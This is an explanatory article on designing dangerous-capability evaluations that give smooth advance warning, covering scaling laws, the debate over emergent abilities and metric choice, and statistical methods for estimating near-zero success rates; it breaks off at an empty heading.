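# Designing dangerous-capability evaluations that give smooth advance warning

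## What it means for an evaluation to give advance warning

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a company's computer network without human help. AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests on new models, and the results inform decisions about how a developer must protect a model and who may use it.

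Using an evaluation to decide when to strengthen a model's safeguards requires four things. The first is a set of tasks, such as fifty simulated networks, each holding a file that the model must steal. The second is a scoring rule that turns the model's attempts into a number, which could be the share of networks from which it got the file. The third is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer or a regulator wants stronger safeguards. The fourth is the safeguards themselves, which might be tighter security around the model, filters that block requests for attack code, or a delayed release.

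Safeguards take time to build. If a test detects an ability only once a model fully has it, the developer must either stop work or continue without them. An advance warning is a result on today's model which indicates that a later model may soon cross the threshold, and the time between the warning and the crossing is the lead time. Whether a test can give such a warning depends on how the ability it measures grows on that test. Researchers found that the broadest measure of a language model's progress follows a very regular curve, yet many specific abilities seemed to appear suddenly.

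### Loss and scaling laws

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training data in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which made 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The log-likelihood of a passage is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole passage, which equals the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

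Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token on text the model has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. A lower loss is better. Some developers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss and carries the same information.

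Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in the computation spent on training, provided that the model has the best size for that computation and enough data to learn from:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$C$ is the computation and $C_c$ a constant that depends on how the text is cut into tokens. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.050}$, or about 0.89, wherever on the curve one starts. For an invented model that begins at a loss of 3.00, the law gives:

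| Computation, relative to the start | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 15.1% |

The last column is the geometric mean, $e^{-L}$. The first three rows are enough to predict the other two. The loss falls regularly, but at this exponent halving it takes about a million times as much computation.

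Researchers call such a relation a scaling law, though it is less general than "law" suggests. Text is never perfectly predictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and a common version of the law includes a minimum loss above zero. The slope also differs between experimental set-ups, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Still, the fit of Kaplan and colleagues held over eight orders of magnitude of computation, which is far more regularity than is usual in machine learning.

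### The jumps reported in 2022

Two papers from 2022 contrasted that regularity with performance on single tasks. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from the AI developer Anthropic, collected cases in which a task score stayed flat as models grew and then rose sharply. Its clearest case was three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI built in a range of sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, guessing earns 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models with up to 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on it, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

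A model's overall performance can improve smoothly with scale even when its performance on single tasks jumps. Ganguli and colleagues argued that any one task is a tiny slice of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change fast without much effect on the average. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season. The comparison helps explain the pattern but gives no way to tell which task will jump next. The curves also rest on few models. OpenAI had no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody saw how performance on addition changed between those sizes.

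Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave this pattern the name still used for it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays near chance up to some critical scale, then rises well above chance. They gathered examples from several model families, 137 abilities in all according to a later survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

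One of those examples is especially relevant to people who test for dangerous capabilities. The Word in Context task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance in the one-shot version, where the model sees a single worked example. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture was the problem and proposed a different one. Then Google trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about five times the computation of the largest models that had failed, and it scored above chance. The developers' explanation was sensible but wrong, since more scale was enough.

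The amount of training computation at which an ability appears also varies between model families. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, performed near chance while a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, trained with less computation, did better. They suggested that better training data and some design changes might explain the difference. So a developer who knows how much computation an ability required in one family of models cannot assume that the next family will require the same amount.

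Both papers are part of the subject's history more than its settled results. Wei and colleagues themselves warned that a scoring rule without partial credit could make steady improvement look like a jump, and others soon developed that warning into a general challenge. Berti and colleagues describe the field's central dispute as whether the jumps are real or an artefact of the metric.

The claims alarmed people concerned with dangerous abilities because, if abilities appear without warning, a score of zero on a hacking test is little evidence about the next model, which may be only one training run away. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that their examples were harmless, but that harmful abilities might appear in the same way at a scale no one had yet tried. They added that because a model accepts any input, an ability can go unnoticed until somebody thinks to ask for it. They also saw a perverse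 incentive, because predictable loss makes large training runs a safe investment and so speeds up development, while unpredictable abilities make the consequences of that development hard to foresee.

### Four properties of a good warning

A good warning comes early enough for developers to put safeguards in place. Scores rise gradually across successive models rather than in one leap. False alarms are rare, because a developer who has twice halted work for nothing will be slow to halt a third time. Scores also rise when the dangerous ability itself grows, not merely when models improve at a related ability.

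An evaluation can have some of these properties without the others, as an invented example shows. A developer worries about models that can break into company networks unaided. It uses a multiple-choice exam on network security as a warning and sets an alert threshold of 60%. An alert threshold is a lower test result, chosen in advance, that signals that the capability threshold may be near. Each model in the series has ten times the computation of the one before.

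| Model | Exam score | Simulated networks broken into |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 0% |
| B | 45% | 0% |
| C | 56% | 0% |
| D | 66% | 0% |
| E | 75% | 3% |
| F | 82% | 60% |

The exam measures knowledge of attacks, which in models A to F happened to grow alongside the ability to carry them out. Scores rise by seven to eleven points with each model, and model D triggers the alert two generations before break-ins become common. But suppose the developer trains a variant of model C on security textbooks. It scores 78% on the exam, which is a false alarm, because it cannot carry out a plan over hundreds of commands and still breaks into nothing. If the developer instead gives model C long practice at operating a computer, break-ins climb to 40% without any warning, because the exam score stays at 56%, below the alert.

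If the developer dropped the exam and relied on the break-in column, it would seldom get a false alarm, because that column tracks the harm almost by construction. But it would also get little warning, because the break-in rate stays at zero for four generations, then rises to 3% and then to 60%. Much of the work of designing these evaluations is looking for a measure that rises earlier than the break-in rate and tracks the harm more closely than the exam score.

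Pretraining loss is the extreme case of a smooth measure, and developers have begun to consider using it for advance warning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI companies should compare their models by loss and let it inform shared safety standards. He reports that, on a fixed data set, his company's models had a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The significance of 0.76 was clear only after those results, because the definition of loss doesn't tie a particular level to ability in mathematics or hacking.

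Loss also does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), though he rates loss highly as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. A warning system based on loss alone would have shown almost no change between the two models.

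### Smooth or abrupt along which axis?

Progress can be smooth when plotted against one variable and sudden when plotted against another. Writers on this subject use at least three: the computation used for training, the training steps within a single run, and calendar time.

The scaling laws and the 2022 papers plot results against training compute. Each point is a separate finished model, and the practical question is whether results from small models can predict those of a large one before anyone pays to train it.

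On the axis of training steps, the developer tests saved copies of a single model as it trains, and a warning has to arrive before the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues found that after an initial phase, a run's loss also follows a power law in the number of steps, so the early part of the curve roughly predicts the rest. However, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues report in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that improvement slows abruptly early in training, which puts a bend in the curve. Small models trained on algorithmic puzzles can plateau for a long time and then improve sharply. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* describes such runs, mostly in shallow networks, and finds that the model often builds a partial solution while its score stays flat. This finding may not carry over to large models and dangerous tasks, but it shows that a flat score doesn't necessarily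 mean the model has stopped changing.

People build safeguards in calendar time, and AI progress measured that way appears to have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses of OpenAI's models by release date for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Measures of ability also sped up, but earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four of them and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The pattern that fit best was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics,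 where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy, so the speed-up may be narrower than it looks.

A trend plotted against calendar time can bend sharply without a break in the underlying relation. In *gw's Shortform*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes a mundane explanation for the METR graph: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research and computation in a few months. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact.

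Under the power law above, if a developer's computation grows fourfold every year, its loss falls by about 7% every year. A second developer keeps its computation constant for two years, then catches up by increasing it sixteenfold in six months. Its loss is flat for two years, then drops by 13% in half a year. Plotted against computation, both developers' losses follow the same line. But if both have a test that gives warning a factor of ten in computation before a dangerous ability appears, the steady developer has about twenty months to prepare. The second has about five months if the warning comes at the start of its catch-up.

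## How all-or-nothing scoring turns gradual improvement into a jump

When plotted against training computation, the same models' performance can rise gradually or jump, depending on how the evaluator scores their answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains many of the jumps reported in 2022. They focused on all-or-nothing metrics, which count an attempt as correct only if every part of it is right. The paper turned the earlier warning by Wei and colleagues into a mathematical model with testable predictions, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the matter as contested.

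*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, explains the idea with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. She can jump a little higher with each month of training. If her coach records only whether she cleared the hurdle, the record will be months of failures followed by a run of successes.

### From a steady loss to a sudden score

Take a task whose answer is a string of $L$ tokens, such as the digits of a sum. ($L$ is a length from here on, and $\ell$ is the model's loss per token on the correct answers.) Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

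$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

They use the power law for illustration, and any loss that falls smoothly would do. The definition of loss then gives the probability of the correct token:

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

which creeps towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose the evaluator awards a point only when all $L$ tokens are right, a metric known as exact match. If each token is right with probability $p$, whatever happens to the others, the chance of a point is

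$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L = \exp\!\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

The evaluator could count mistakes instead. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the model's answer has the right length, this is at most the number of wrong tokens, and the expected number of wrong tokens is

$$\text{token edit distance} \approx L(1-p)$$

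The edit distance therefore falls in proportion to the error rate, while exact match depends on the $L$-th power of $p$. For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

Most of the learning happens while the exact-match score is low. Between the first and second rows, the model eliminates four of its six mistakes and gains 12 points on exact match. Between the third and fourth rows, it eliminates less than one mistake and gains 46 points.

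In real tests, limited resolution and wide gaps between model sizes make the rise look even sharper. Resolution is the smallest success rate that a test can distinguish from zero. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, and a model with a true success rate of 0.08% has a 92% chance of getting every question wrong. The GPT-3 family has a wide gap between model sizes. If a family contained only the models in the first and third rows of the table, its score would go from nothing to 36% in a single step.

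In this formula, lengthening the answer shifts the curve of score against $\log N$ to the right without changing its shape. With $\alpha = -0.5$, a model needs 400 times as many parameters to reach a given score on a 20-token answer as on a one-token answer. Under these assumptions, an evaluator worried about success on long answers can watch short versions of the same task, where models will start to succeed much earlier.

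### Multiple-choice questions and the Brier score

The power of $L$ can't explain jumps on multiple-choice exams, where the answer may be a single letter. There, the jump can come from the grading, which usually gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. Suppose that on a question with two options, four successive models give the correct one a probability of 0.40, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the grade changes only between the second and third models, whose probabilities differ the least. The average over a whole exam jumps only if the grades on many questions change from 0 to 1 at about the same scale. Otherwise it rises gradually.

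Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the grade with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging probability forecasts. For a question with two possible outcomes, they take it as the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one. The four models above would score 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16, where lower is better, and nothing special happens at one half. With more options, the general form is

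$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\left(\hat{p}_{t,i} - y_{t,i}\right)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of questions, $C$ the number of options, $\hat{p}_{t,i}$ the probability that the model gives option $i$ on question $t$, and $y_{t,i}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest.

This general form of the Brier score can mislead because it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. On a question with four options, a model that gives the correct option 0.25 and one wrong option 0.75 scores 1.125. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75, which is better, even though it is guessing and gives the correct option the same probability as the first model. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that the Brier scores of real models improved while the models were still doing no better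 than a uniform guess. An evaluator who treated that improvement as a warning would raise a false alarm.

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) fixed the flaw by grouping all the wrong options together. Their version uses only the correct option's share of the probability the model gives to the available options. Both models in the example above give the correct option the same share, so the spurious gain disappears.

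### Testing the explanation on arithmetic, benchmarks and images

If the metric causes the jump, rescoring the same answers with another metric should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four versions of GPT-3 that the public could query, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, performance jumped with model size when scored by exact match. When the researchers rescored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

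They then went back to exact match and generated many more test questions. Every model in the family, including the smallest, scored above chance. Each model's accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer grew longer, as $p^L$ predicts. The above-chance scores are the paper's most useful result for someone running a dangerous-capability evaluation, because they show that a published score of zero may be a small success rate that the test had too few questions to detect. Sampling methods built for tiny rates can sometimes measure it.

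Four models are weak evidence that a curve is smooth, however, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next. Berti and colleagues also question whether edit distance suits arithmetic. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo defended partial credit by asking how well a model predicts the first digit of a sum, then the second, then the third. The article gives the example that 376 is a far better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34. But edit distance compares symbols and ignores numerical size, so it treats 978 as no worse than 376, because each has one wrong digit. A falling edit distance shows that the model's output looks more like the correct answer, which is related to knowing how to add but not the same.

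For models that they could not query, the researchers turned to published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They computed an emergence score for each combination of task, metric and model family. Apart from a sign for the direction of change, it is the range of the results divided by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes:

$$\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

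At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics had a high emergence score for any combination of task and model family. In Wei's hand-annotated list, emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of those abilities appeared under two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact match. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on several tasks under multiple-choice grade, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

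The count depends on the cutoff. In an example from Berti and colleagues, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the cutoff, though most people would call the last step a jump. The 92% figure is also a share of the emergent cases, so we can't tell how often exact match produces a jump without knowing how many tasks used each metric. Chance may explain some cases too. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (they say a million), enough for a few jumps to appear by luck.

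Some older evidence counts against the idea that all-or-nothing scoring causes the jumps. Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for text that resembles the reference, and found that the jumps remained. This is partly because partial credit does not guarantee a smooth score. BLEU compares runs of up to four consecutive words, so a perfect three-word answer can get zero because it contains no run of four. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE changed sharply when the error rate per token changed slightly. These findings do not explain the jumps under BLEURT.

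In their last test, the researchers tried to create emergent abilities by changing the scoring in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the count rose sharply at a particular network size. They produced similar jumps in networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network got every image in a group of up to five right.

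The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but they can't show that a metric created any particular jump in a language model. The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." That does not follow from the experiments, which all rescored existing models.

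### A nearly correct answer is still wrong

Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergence, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, using the sum 15 + 23 as an example. A user wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does not help to test whether the model can add, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. If people care about exact match, then a jump in exact match is a real event, even if something else was changing smoothly underneath.

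This also applies to dangerous capabilities. An exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) with one wrong memory address usually just crashes its target, and a developer worried about theft from a network wants to know whether the model gets the file. An all-or-nothing score therefore often describes the harm correctly, but that doesn't settle whether it is the right score for early warning. On that question, Wei and his critics are closer than they seem. Wei writes that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict exact match from small models, but that he had not seen substantial evidence that it could. His team had found that loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance, but they could not use that to make a forecast.

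The harder problem is that Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth metrics after the large models' results were in. An analyst with forty metrics to try can often find one that gives a smooth curve through existing data. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Windows on Theory adds that for many real tasks, nobody knows how to break the task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. An evaluator can score a sum digit by digit, but may have to guess what the parts of an attack on an unfamiliar network are.

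A smooth metric can also fail to warn of a jump. Wu and Lo studied a BIG-Bench task in which the model must unscramble a word. Exact match stayed low and then jumped, while edit distance improved steadily among the smaller models and then went flat. Across models, the two metrics were poorly correlated. A developer who had chosen edit distance in advance because of the GPT-3 results would have had no usable warning of the jump in exact match.

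### Mapping a smooth score back to exact match

What would answer Wei is a forecast made before the large model exists, expressed in the score that matters. The mathematics above suggests how to make one. Taking logarithms of the exact-match formula gives

$$-\log(\text{exact match}) \approx L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

so the negative logarithm of the score should itself follow a power law. An evaluator can fit that law to small models, extend it to the size of the planned model, and convert the result back into a success rate.

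OpenAI did something very close to this with GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, before training had finished. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, which followed an approximate power law, from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast, for the third easiest group, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

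This is evidence against the claim that pass-or-fail scores cannot be forecast, because nobody could have picked the metric to suit the result. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would first show. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it works only on problems that the small models sometimes solve, given enough attempts.

Later work has made the approach more systematic without removing that limit. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted the same kind of law to twelve benchmarks:

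$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{a}}$$

Here $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, $C$ is training computation, and $A$ and $a$ are constants for each benchmark. For models with up to 6.7 times the computation of any in the fit, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The worst case was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. But the fit included only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. A developer whose models all score zero on a hacking test therefore has no usable data to fit.

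In principle, a smooth proxy could make accuracy easier to forecast. Forecasters would first predict the loss on correct answers from computation, then predict accuracy from that loss. Krajewski and colleagues also tried this two-stage method, but its average error was 4.4 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for fitting accuracy directly. The two-stage curves often fitted the existing data better, but errors from the first stage grew in the second. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results for the second stage in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. On school mathematics problems, the relation between the probability of a reference solution and the pass rate stayed stable even when they fitted it on models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation. However, the resulting forecasts were only about as accurate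 as those from computation alone.

For multiple-choice tests, Wu and Lo found that accuracy was almost a straight-line function of their modified Brier score, and that they could estimate the line from models below the jump. They still had to predict the Brier score, which also turned sharply upwards on some tasks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in the answer. This score is continuous but stays close to exact match, because one bad token is enough to fail. Some abrupt differences between models remained even with this score.

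### What the mapping assumes

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that each token is right or wrong independently of the others, and they say that this assumption is false. How much this matters depends on the formula's inputs. For a single question with a single correct answer, multiplying the token probabilities doesn't require independence. Each probability is already conditional on the tokens before it, so their product is exactly the probability that the model, sampling from its own distribution, writes that answer.

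Averaging the loss over questions before applying the formula makes the predicted score too low. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.01 per token on half of the questions and 0.60 on the other half, with answers of 20 tokens. It gets 82% of the first half right and practically none of the second, so its exact-match score is 41%. The average loss is 0.305, for which the formula gives a score of only 0.2%. The error always goes in this direction, because when mistakes cluster in some questions, more of the other answers are free of them. A developer who relies on the average loss will therefore expect a dangerous ability later than it arrives. Calculating the probability for each question and then averaging avoids this error.

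Extrapolating from short answers to long ones is even riskier. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models, without tools, on tasks that repeat one operation many times, such as shifting every letter in a string or adding long numbers. If errors were independent, accuracy would fall exponentially with length. That law did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task the paper analysed. Accuracy stayed high and then collapsed, at lengths between 7 and 344 steps. The paper models this with an error rate per step that is multiplied by a constant, between 1.003 and 1.10, for each step added to the task. For a hypothetical model with a starting rate of 0.001 and a factor of 1.05, accuracy is 95% at 20 steps. Extrapolating from that as if errors were independent gives 78% at 100 steps,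 but the fitted form gives about four in a million.

Errors depend on each other partly because models read their own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted mistakes in the history. The more mistakes they planted, the more new ones the models made. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. This effect distorts edit distance more than exact match, because an exact-match attempt fails at the first mistake and later ones don't change its score, while edit distance counts them all. But accuracy also declined over a long task when the history was free of errors, and that decline lowers exact match directly.

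*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that in ordinary text the formula overstates how much accuracy falls as answers get longer, because only 5% to 10% of tokens are hard and the rest follow almost automatically. If an answer depends on two hard tokens and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it gets the answer right 49% of the time, whether the answer has 20 tokens or 40. The paper bases this argument on other researchers' findings and does not test it on any one benchmark, whereas Hou and colleagues measured a steeper decline than the formula predicts. Both can be true, because in a letter-shifting task the model can get any token wrong.

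The mapping also requires a single correct string. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and thousands of texts can lead to the same correct sum. Similarly, many sequences of commands can break into the same network. The chance of success is then the total probability of all the texts that work, and the loss on one reference solution is only a rough guide to it.

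## Measuring success rates close to zero

A model that breaks into a network once in every 500 attempts will almost always score zero on a test of ten attempts, just like a model that can't do it at all. As with GPT-3's arithmetic, only more testing can tell the two apart. This matters for advance warning because a success rate can climb from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1% over several generations of models while scores on a small test stay at zero.

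### What a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others, it fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$ this is close to $3/n$, so it is called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in emergency medicine, where doctors have to put an upper bound on the risk of events they have not yet observed.

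After ten failures, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 26%. The model may therefore already be able to break into about one network in four, which most developers would count as having the ability. After 100 failures the bound is 3%. A model with that success rate is little use to an attacker who gets one try before the defenders notice, but an attacker who can retry freely would need about 33 attempts on average to succeed. After 1,000 failures the bound is 0.3%. At that rate a success takes about 330 attempts on average, which is a serious threat only if attempts take few resources and failures go unnoticed.

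These bounds are weaker than they look. If the true rate equals the bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluator did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance is below 1%, the evaluator must make about 300 times as many attempts as the attacker will, and all of them must fail.

An evaluator can also choose the rate first and work out the number of attempts. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the condition as

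$$n \geq \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the rate to rule out and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error. With $\alpha$ at 5%, ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 straight failures, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes 29,956.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed fixing the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until $r$ of them pass, and estimates the success rate from the number of tries $K$:

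$$\text{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and gave up on a question after about 100,000 tries. The resolution therefore depends only on how much computation the evaluator will use. The estimate is too high on average because an early lucky success produces a very large value. With $r = 1$ and a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%. Waiting for at least two successes and using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ removes this bias.

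To forecast a larger model, Hu and colleagues assumed that the success rate follows the same form as the exact-match formula:

$$\text{PU} \approx \exp\!\left(-cN^{-\alpha}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are now constants fitted to the data. The researchers trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and one on code mixed with general text. They fitted the law to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the largest model, using either one curve for the whole task or a separate curve for each question.

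| Task and training data | Actual rate | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's main result is in the first row, where the forecast missed by 0.05% of the true value. On Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a string of emojis, the same approach missed by 19%. That is still impressive, because people often cite the task as an emergent ability and an ordinary test would probably record the success rate as zero. But the largest model whose performance was forecast had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest in the fit. A developer planning a model with ten or a hundred times the computation would have to extrapolate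 much further.

The law also failed on some tasks. Hu and colleagues tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, the success rate accelerated as models grew, so the law fitted to the small models would have underestimated the success rate of the large ones. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries. The method also doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide small differences in ability. Guessing can interfere with other tasks too, so the researchers removed films whose titles are common words.

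### From rare success to common success

The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is called pass@k. For a single task with success rate $p$, it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, suits dangerous tasks where an attacker can retry and recognise success. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on ability and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, as a pessimistic one. It also criticises the many studies that report only pass@1, too often from a single run.

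A hypothetical series of models shows how pass@k connects rare success in current models with common success in later ones. Each model has four times as many parameters as the one before, and its success rate follows the law above with $\alpha = 0.5$, so the negative logarithm of the rate halves from one model to the next.

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 1,000 |
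|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| C | 3.2% | 27% | over 99.9% |
| D | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| E | 42% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The last two columns also give the chances that a test of 10 or 1,000 attempts records any success. The larger test will probably detect the ability in model B, three generations before the model that succeeds on 42% of single attempts. The smaller test will probably miss it until model D. Model B is already dangerous when used by anyone who can make 1,000 attempts.

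Training can also make rare successes common. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning on hard problems needs batches large enough to contain some successes. Once a model succeeds occasionally, a developer can reward those successes, and the success rate may then rise faster than a scaling law fitted to model size would predict.

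### Predicting many attempts from few

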